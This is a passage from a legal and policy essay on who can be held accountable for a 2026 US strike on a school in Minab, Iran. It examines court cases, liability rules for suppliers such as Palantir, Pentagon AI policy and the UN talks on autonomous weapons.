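Critics object that the doctrine can attribute a guilty state of mind to a company when none of its employees had one. Hagemann and Grinstein argued in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) that lawyers had read far more into the case than it supports. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government use collective knowledge to prove that a contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, had knowingly made false claims for payment. If the court had allowed this, a company could be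 liable for fraud even if none of its employees knew that a claim was false.

For a state, we can often avoid the difficulty of combining what different people knew into a single mind. The analyst's note matters because a feasible check would have found it, whether or not the state "knew" what was in it. Her failure to report and the commander's failure to check are both conduct of the state, and together they may breach the duty to verify.

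There has to be a limit on what counts as a state's knowledge, because a large armed force has millions of files and almost any fact is known to someone in it. It would be unreasonable to count a remark in a retired officer's private notebook. A list of clinics kept by the same command is different because software could compare it with the target list in minutes. The 2019 note about the school in Minab falls between these cases. How easily target developers could have found it depends on how many offices used the tool and whether anyone could search it by location.

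Combining what different people knew is much harder to justify for an accusation of recklessness, like the one the UN mission made against "the US", because an analyst who knows about a school but not about a strike has not consciously taken any risk. The old audit of the database and the reported alerts are more useful for assessing recklessness than the analyst's note.

### The Chora judgment

A Dutch case shows how a civil court can rule against a state without knowing exactly what went wrong. In June 2007, during a battle with the Taliban near Chora, Afghanistan, Dutch forces bombed a walled farm compound and killed civilians. Survivors and relatives sued the Netherlands. The state argued that the compound was a military target because the Taliban had been using it.

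The Hague District Court ruled for the claimants on 23 November 2022. It asked whether a reasonable commander could have considered the compound a military target on the information available at the time, not whether it turned out to be civilian. This test is close to the Rendulic rule. The state could not adequately show that the compound met it. Fighters had reportedly last fired from the compound about 15 hours before the bombing, and the state did not show what information justified targeting it after that. The court held that the attack was unlawful and that the state had to pay compensation, with the amount to be decided later.

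The claimants could not have known what Dutch officers saw on the night of the strike, so it was fair to expect the state to explain its choice. In a case like Chora, a state that cannot do so loses, which gives armed forces a reason to keep records. Criminal law does not give them that reason, because a missing strike log may leave a prosecutor unable to prove an officer's guilt.

One objection to this reasoning is that a commander may have had good grounds that nobody wrote down during a battle, and 15 years later even an honest state may be unable to reconstruct them. Another is that some evidence may be too secret to give to the claimants. These objections are weaker for a fixed target that staff have had on file for years, because they had time to record why they listed it.

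Chora was also a first-instance decision under Dutch civil law, and courts elsewhere have ruled differently. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims over a 2009 air strike near Kunduz, which a German colonel had ordered and which killed dozens of people around two stolen fuel tankers. The court held that the German law on compensation for officials' wrongdoing did not cover military operations abroad, and that the colonel had in any case not breached his duties, given the information he had.

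### War torts

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a more general remedy in *War Torts* (2016). A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the victim can claim damages. Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could seriously violate the law of war without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so nobody could be convicted of a war crime. She argued that states should be liable for such violations, which she called "war torts". She compared the change to the growth of tort law during the Industrial Revolution, when machines accidentally injured many people.

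This would also suit decision support. The families of the clinic's patients would have to prove whose missile it was and what it hit, but not what the commander was thinking. In a second article with the same title in 2022, Crootof proposed that states should also pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks. Families would then have a claim even if comparing the lists had not been feasible.

A state already owes reparation for a violation, but normally to another state, whose government may settle the claim cheaply or never make one. This weakens the objection that Crootof's 2016 proposal adds little to existing law. The proposal would need a body that could hear claims and make states pay, and the states most likely to face large claims have the least reason to create one.

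Another worry is that rich states could treat compensation as an ordinary cost of war and a licence to kill civilians. Supporters can answer that states now often pay nothing. After the 2015 attack on the MSF hospital, the US military gave families about $6,000 for each person killed.

Liability is less certain to make anyone more careful. In the list with 90 old entries, 3 per cent of those entries are wrong. If each mistaken strike kills 20 people, the expected number of deaths is 54. At $150,000 each, the lower rate for Flight 655, the state would owe $8.1 million. Checking the entries takes 15 hours, which costs $1,500 if an analyst's time is worth $100 an hour. Even at $6,000 a death, the state would owe $324,000, more than 200 times the cost of the check.

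If money governed these decisions, armed forces would already check. But the commander who skips the check doesn't pay for it, because compensation comes years later and from another budget. War torts might still change behaviour if each command had to report its payments publicly or fund them itself. This could also tempt commanders to deny strikes or avoid counting the dead, and a defender could hide among civilians to increase what the attacker has to pay. Compensating the families is a better argument for the proposal than deterrence.

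### Defects, bad data and misuse

A supplier's responsibility depends on what went wrong. The AI Incident Database's *Palantir* page lists Palantir as a developer and the US military as the deployer in connection with the Minab strike. These labels describe what each organisation did, without assigning fault. The table shows three different failures at the depot.

| Failure | What happens | Who is mainly responsible | Evidence that would help prove it |
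|---|---|---|---|
| Defective software | The program merges two records and gives the description from 2013 the date of the newer one | The supplier | The program version, its inputs and its output |
| Poor data | The command supplies an entry that still describes the clinic as a fuel store | The agency that maintains the entry | The entry's provenance |
| Misuse | The supplier warns against using the ranking without a current image, and the command does so anyway | The command | The warning, the contract and the log of use |

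The failures often overlap. If the supplier knows that many entries are old but designs a target list with no column for their age, the data are poor and the design may be defective too. A warning in the manual does not help much if the screen's design leads officers to ignore it. If the command asked for a short list without dates so that it could move faster, it shares responsibility for the design.

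Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault at Minab. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also pointed to outdated data and reported that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not been decisive. But even if Maven only repeated an old label, it may have presented that label badly. To rule out such a defect, investigators would need to know whether Maven displayed the age of the entry and the alerts attached to it.

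### Barriers to suing in American courts

Under the principle of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many claims about careless officials, but its exceptions cover almost any strike abroad. One excludes claims arising from the combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war. Another excludes claims arising in a foreign country, and the Supreme Court held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that this exception applies whenever the harm occurs abroad. Proving that someone made the crucial mistake in Florida would therefore not help the Minab families.

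Suppliers have their own protection, from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if it can show that:

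1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment met them.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that the government should be free to choose a design that trades safety for performance, and that suppliers would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government. This reasoning makes sense for a hatch that military engineers examined and accepted, but it fits AI software less well. The government did not specify how a commercial language model should weigh an old label against a new photograph, and a supplier may update the software every few weeks. A general requirement such as "rank targets by importance" is not obviously a reasonably precise specification.

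But suppliers may not need *Boyle*, because courts have also applied the combatant activities exception to private companies. After the USS Vincennes shot down Flight 655, relatives sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims. It held that during combat the armed forces owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against, and that a suit against the manufacturers would impose that duty indirectly.

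*Koohi* is the closest precedent for Minab because it also involved Iranian civilians, a mistaken identification and an American computer system. The relatives lost without a trial on whether the system was defective. In 2025 the Supreme Court took up a related case, *Hencely v. Fluor*, to decide whether a military contractor keeps this kind of protection from lawsuits even if it broke its contract and disobeyed the military's orders. The case was brought by a soldier wounded by a suicide bomber at Bagram air base in Afghanistan. A suit against a supplier over Minab would have to start from the ruling in *Hencely*.

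The arguments for these barriers are that judges are poorly placed to review battlefield decisions and that soldiers should not have to think about lawsuits while under fire. Both arguments are weaker for a programmer who merges two dates incorrectly in an office a year before the war. If courts also protect the supplier from liability for such errors, only the armed force that bought the system can hold the supplier to account, through the contract, and it may prefer not to publicise a defect in a system it is still using.

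European law is moving in the other direction for products in general. A directive that EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, too late for the strike on Minab, expressly treats software as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

### What suppliers can see

*Boyle* protects a supplier that discloses the dangers it knows about, so it matters how much suppliers can find out. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei said in June he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played at Minab. That may be accurate, because Claude reached the military through Maven, another company's product, and Anthropic would not normally see classified prompts. If it did not see them, it could not have noticed that officers were relying on Claude for something it did badly.

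That ignorance reduces Anthropic's blame for one strike, but it does not settle whether the company should have sold the model on those terms. A supplier can avoid finding out, like the approver who never opened the satellite image. The law may even encourage this, because the third *Boyle* condition requires a supplier to warn only about dangers it actually knows of. A company that does not study how its software fails in combat therefore has nothing to report.

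A contract could require the armed force to report serious errors to the supplier without revealing targets. From a report such as "The program showed a 2024 date for a 2013 description", an engineer could work out what to fix without learning anything about the depot. The supplier would then have to warn its other customers. If it failed to, it could no longer claim after another strike that it hadn't known about the error.

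A supplier may hesitate to insist on such terms. After Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on the use of Claude, the US government labelled it a "supply chain risk". The company sued in two federal courts in March 2026, alleging that officials had retaliated against it for its views on AI safety (Michigan Public, 2026). That dispute was about limits on use, not access to records, but other companies may conclude that asking the Pentagon for either is risky.

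### Cases over Minab

The first known court hearing for the Minab families took place in Tehran. Al-Alam, Iran's state-run Arabic channel, reported that it began on 24 November 2026 before a chamber that hears international claims, and called it a trial of those involved in the strike. *‘They never came home’* (2026), from the state's English-language channel Press TV, described it as a civil hearing at which survivors and bereaved families testified. A civil court could award damages but not convict anyone.

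The Iranian government also says it has gone to court abroad. Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) reported that the government had submitted evidence in the United States and the four European countries. Vice President Majid Ansari said some suits had been filed and others were still being registered, according to a summary of that report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). Neither outlet identified a court, defendant or case number, so it is unclear whether the families are claimants or whether any suit names a supplier.

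Claimants could easily obtain a judgment in Tehran but would struggle to enforce it. Press TV's *Iranian courts demand US pay $290 billion for decades-long hostile actions* (2026) reports that an Iranian judicial official put the total of Iranian judgments against the United States at more than $290 billion and said that some had been enforced, but gave no figure for the amount collected. Courts elsewhere are unlikely to help, because in 2012 the ICJ held, in a case between Germany and Italy, that states are immune in foreign courts even for serious violations by their armed forces during a war. A European court would probably dismiss a suit against the United States on this ground before examining the evidence. A private supplier has no such general immunity, but the claimants would have to show what its software did, and the Pentagon holds most of that evidence.

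Iran took the downing of Flight 655 to the ICJ in 1989, relying partly on a friendship treaty with the United States. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2018, and the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Without that consent, a state seeking compensation has to negotiate, and in the case of Flight 655 it took more than seven years for the United States to pay.

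## Rules that name responsible people in advance

Lawsuits and prosecutions begin after people have died, and those over Minab depend largely on evidence the Pentagon holds. An armed force can also decide before any strike who must check a target, who may approve it, who can stop the attack and who will be accountable for the result.

In the imaginary fuel depot case, such a rule might make the software leave a site off the day's list if its newest image is more than two years old. The site would go back on once a data officer, named on the duty roster, had looked at a current image and recorded what it shows. The commander could skip this check only by signing a waiver that gives a reason. Any staff member could call a halt, and the head of targeting would have to explain mistakes to investigators.

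Commanders reportedly ignored alerts about old data before the Minab strike. One way to test a rule of this kind is to ask whether it would have required someone to act on those alerts, and whether investigators could later have identified that person.

To name a responsible person in advance, a rule must both assign a duty and identify who holds it, and many rules do only one of these. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, but in a large headquarters that could be dozens of people. A login record identifies the officer who dismissed an alert, but she may have had no duty to act on it.

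None of the instruments in the table is both binding and clearly applicable to software like Maven.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How anyone enforces it | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons | The US military and defence officials | Internally, through orders and approvals | Mostly not |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, on legal reviews of new weapons | States that have joined the Protocol | Each state reviews its own weapons | Disputed |
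| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Nobody legally; endorsing states make a political commitment | No mechanism | Yes |
| Documents from the summits on military AI | Nobody legally | No mechanism | Yes |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | Nobody; they are recommendations | No mechanism | Some do |
| Draft text on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | Undecided | Not if people choose the specific target |

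### Directive 3000.09 and newer Pentagon policy

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve most kinds of autonomous weapon before developers begin work on them. A similar group must approve each of these weapons again before units receive it. The Deputy Secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

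The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, but it exempts them from the senior review. This category includes a Tomahawk fired at a chosen building, as well as weapons that point out possible targets to an operator or rank them. The directive is more naturally read as not applying to Maven, which has similar functions but is not itself a weapon. Maven passes recommendations to people who then order a strike with something else.

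An inquiry could easily find out which three officials had approved an autonomous weapon under the directive, but approving a weapon is a different decision from ordering a strike. The officials would have judged the weapon's design, perhaps years before the strike, and none of them would have received an alert about a building in Minab.

Newer policy has mostly aimed at speed. A January 2026 Department of War memo created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, which on its face includes much of Directive 3000.09. The memo also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. A supplier that accepts those terms can no longer refuse particular lawful uses, so one fewer party could stop them.

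In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of the fiscal year (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). This status normally gives a system a stable budget and a manager responsible for its cost and performance, but it does not establish who is responsible for a target. At the conference Harper covered, one official said Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, and another said it had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. With so many users, a rule that makes "the user" responsible for checking the data does not identify a responsible person until a command assigns the task to a particular post.

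### Whether targeting software needs a legal review

Article 36 applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States has not, but the Pentagon has had its own weapons review policy since 1974. States do not have to publish their reviews, and no international body checks that they conduct them.

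Lawyers disagree about whether targeting software needs review under Article 36. One objection is that software destroys nothing by itself, and if everything that informs an attack needed review, lawyers would have to examine maps and spreadsheets. But "means or method" is broader than "weapon", and a program that chooses which 90 buildings a commander considers may affect civilians more than a new type of fuse. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued for reviewing decision-support systems. A sensible rule would require review of programs that recommend or rank targets, which would include Maven but not an ordinary map.

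A good review could have helped at Minab. The reviewing lawyer might have asked whether Maven displayed the age of each fact and what happened when a user ignored an alert. She could have withheld approval until the system blocked any target with an uncleared alert. But Article 36 does not require her to ask these questions, and a review before purchase cannot reveal that a building later became a school. Investigators could identify the lawyer who signed the review, but they would need other evidence to identify the officer who should have acted on the day of the strike.

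Timing is another difficulty, because suppliers keep changing the software. A meeting page from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on procurement. According to the page, this is when buyers specify how people and machines will interact and when legal reviews take place. A contract could require a new review whenever an update changes how the program ranks targets, and name the official who decides whether an update is big enough to need one.

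### Political declarations and UN resolutions

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They agree that senior officials should oversee military AI with high-consequence applications, including but not limited to weapons. They also agree to train staff to understand the limits of these systems and avoid automation bias, and to use auditable methods and data.

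The declaration's breadth is useful because it covers software that ranks targets, which is clearly a high-consequence application. But "senior officials" could mean a minister, a general or a committee. A state could therefore comply fully without deciding who must respond to an alert about old data.

Governments have discussed similar questions at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a call to action, and about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint" at the second, in Seoul in 2024. Support fell at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in early February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final document, Reuters reported. The document affirmed human responsibility and encouraged clear chains of command. China did not sign it, nor did the United States, whose forces struck the school in Minab about three weeks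 after the summit.

The UN General Assembly has passed two series of resolutions, one on autonomous weapons and one on military AI in general, which includes decision support. The latest resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with the United States and Russia voting against. In the series on military AI, the Assembly affirmed in December 2024, by 159 votes to 2, that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life, from design to use. These votes help to show what most governments find acceptable, and diplomats can cite them in later negotiations, but the resolutions do not assign a task to any officer.

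### The draft text on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Since 2017, a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) has discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the treaty. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, defines such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks.

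The December draft would prohibit these weapons if they are inherently indiscriminate, or if users cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also operate the weapons under a "responsible chain of command and control", with a human assessing the legal obligations, and take steps against automation bias.

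Under the draft, states "must" ensure individual accountability and have effective internal means of investigating incidents, but they only "should" provide screens that people can understand, clear instructions and training. The wording is therefore stronger on assigning blame after an incident than on giving operators what they would need to avoid being at fault.

The group then changed the text and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The transcript of the previous day's meeting, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), explains some of the changes. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had removed a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things, because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked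 weakening existing duties. Austria regretted the removal. The chair had also cut a later paragraph to its essentials to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs. Judging by its position, this was probably the paragraph on investigating incidents.

The draft's wording changed from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The draft still included the principle that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine when Peru's delegate praised that principle, according to the United Nations record of the discussion.

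The definition determines whether any of this would apply to a strike like the one on Minab. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding of the exclusion for specific targets before the group adopted its report. The definition excludes a weapon if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the target or group of targets. It covers a weapon if they choose only a category and the system determines which objects to attack. It therefore excludes a missile aimed at the depot but covers a drone sent to destroy any fuel store in the region.

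This leaves a loophole for hurried approval. During the talks, one delegation argued that the essential question was "who determines the target to be engaged", and that once people had determined it, they had already made the critical judgement (United Nations transcript). That is true of a planner who has studied the site, but an officer who accepts a recommendation after five seconds has determined the target only formally. A state could keep a system outside the rules by adding an approval button, even if nobody had time to check the recommendations before pressing it.

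### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. Most participants wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 supporters, although JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes them more precisely as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

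The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the final night. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold openly favours a treaty, but JURIST reports the same result. The experts have a mandate to elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward.

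Opponents of a new treaty want different things. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye joined the consensus on the experts' report but objected to using it as a basis for a binding instrument, and said that references to control should not require constant direct human control of a weapon.

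The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules on autonomous weapons soon. Since 2021 it has recommended banning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people, and limiting the rest. In August, ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a treaty should contain. During the conference, it urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control, and it later said it regretted the conference's outcome. It has separately advised armed forces to use decision-support software to assist people's legal judgements, not to replace them.

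In den Bosch told Reuters in March, in a report carried by ThePrint, that supporters of a treaty say it would close gaps in accountability. For stale data, the opponents have a point, because the law already required the planners at Minab to verify their target. But nobody had decided which officer had to do it, and neither existing law nor the December draft specifies one. This doesn't weaken the case for a treaty on weapons that choose their own targets, since there may be no officer who knows what such a weapon is about to hit. It does suggest that families in a case like Minab would gain more from changes in a command's own procedures than from a treaty.

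### Central Command's changes after Minab

Central Command has made some of these changes. The Yeshiva World, summarising a Bloomberg report from September, writes that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also uses more public information about civilian activity near targets and has strengthened procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

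These changes address the right failure. Public information had shown the school for years, so a program that compared it with the database entry could have detected the contradiction without the analyst's 2019 note. Software can also repeat the comparison every night for thousands of sites, which no team of analysts could do.

But Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases, and officials stress that it does not select or remove targets by itself, so a person still has to resolve each flag. The published account does not identify the post responsible for this or establish whether an unresolved flag blocks a strike. If unresolved flags do not block strikes, commanders can ignore them, as they reportedly ignored the earlier alerts.

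The software may also make new mistakes. Suppose it checks the depot against a business directory and misses a clinic there because the clinic never registered. A reviewer might take the result as confirmation that the site is military, when it shows only that the directory has no entry. The command would need to tell staff which sources the program searched and how old they were, and keep someone responsible for targets the program doesn't flag.

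Senator Tim Kaine came closest to asking for the missing rule in his July letter. He asked how analysts report doubts about a target and what formal procedures exist for reviewing the target afterwards. A useful answer would state which post receives the doubt, the deadline for resolving it and whether the target stays on the list in the meantime. Taking the target off by default would require the people who want to strike it to show that it is still military, whereas leaving it on would require the analyst to persuade others to remove it.

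### What Congress has proposed

Congress has relied largely on reporting requirements. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the relevant committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires annual reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Both requirements help lawmakers monitor weapons policy, but a report on autonomous weapons need not mention Maven.

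After the dispute with Anthropic, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026, which would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. The bill would not have changed the result at Minab if, as officials maintain, a human authorised that strike. The restriction on Hegseth's travel funds in this year's defence bill could help the public learn who ignored a warning, but it places no duty on officers who see future warnings.

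*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, criticises the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Pausing all strikes would be hard to justify while an enemy is launching missiles, but Congress could require a pause only for the kind of target involved in the mistake. After Minab, that might have meant pausing strikes on fixed sites with old images until somebody had cleared the alerts on them. The law would have to name the official who orders the pause and the one who may end it, because a commander under pressure for targets has little reason to pause voluntarily.

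### A name without time or information

The obvious objection to all such rules is that they may only supply someone to blame. Suppose the data officer for the depot works alone on an eight-hour shift, and 600 of the 1,000 entries on the list carry an alert, which leaves her 48 seconds for each. An inquiry could easily find her because her name is on every clearance, but she would be a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors she had little time to catch. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) similarly argues that, with weapons, meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

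This objection is a good one against a rule that only assigns a name, but it is weaker if targets stay off the list until someone clears them. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the officer can check 48 entries in her shift, and the other 552 wait. The command would need 13 officers to check all 600 in one shift. If it has only one, the commander must either accept fewer strikes or sign a waiver. He then has to deal with the shortage of time as well, and a signed waiver records that he knew about it.

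Under this default, a missile launcher may fire while its entry waits for a check, so the rule should probably exempt targets that move. Commanders could also sign one waiver for all 552 entries every morning. Investigators would then know whom to question, but any school on the list would be no safer. Limiting the number of waivers, or requiring a more senior officer to sign each one for a building in a town, would make such blanket waivers harder.

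Naming one person may also encourage colleagues to stop looking for problems themselves. Appointing a safety lead helped the teams of AI agents, but that lead had the power to fix problems, which a data officer who can only message the database's owners lacks. The officer would need access to current images, the authority to put a target on hold, and protection from a superior who resents the delay.

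A fair rule would therefore also name the people who decide how many officers check targets and how many targets they must clear. At Central Command, that would include whoever approved the reported cuts to the civilian-harm team.
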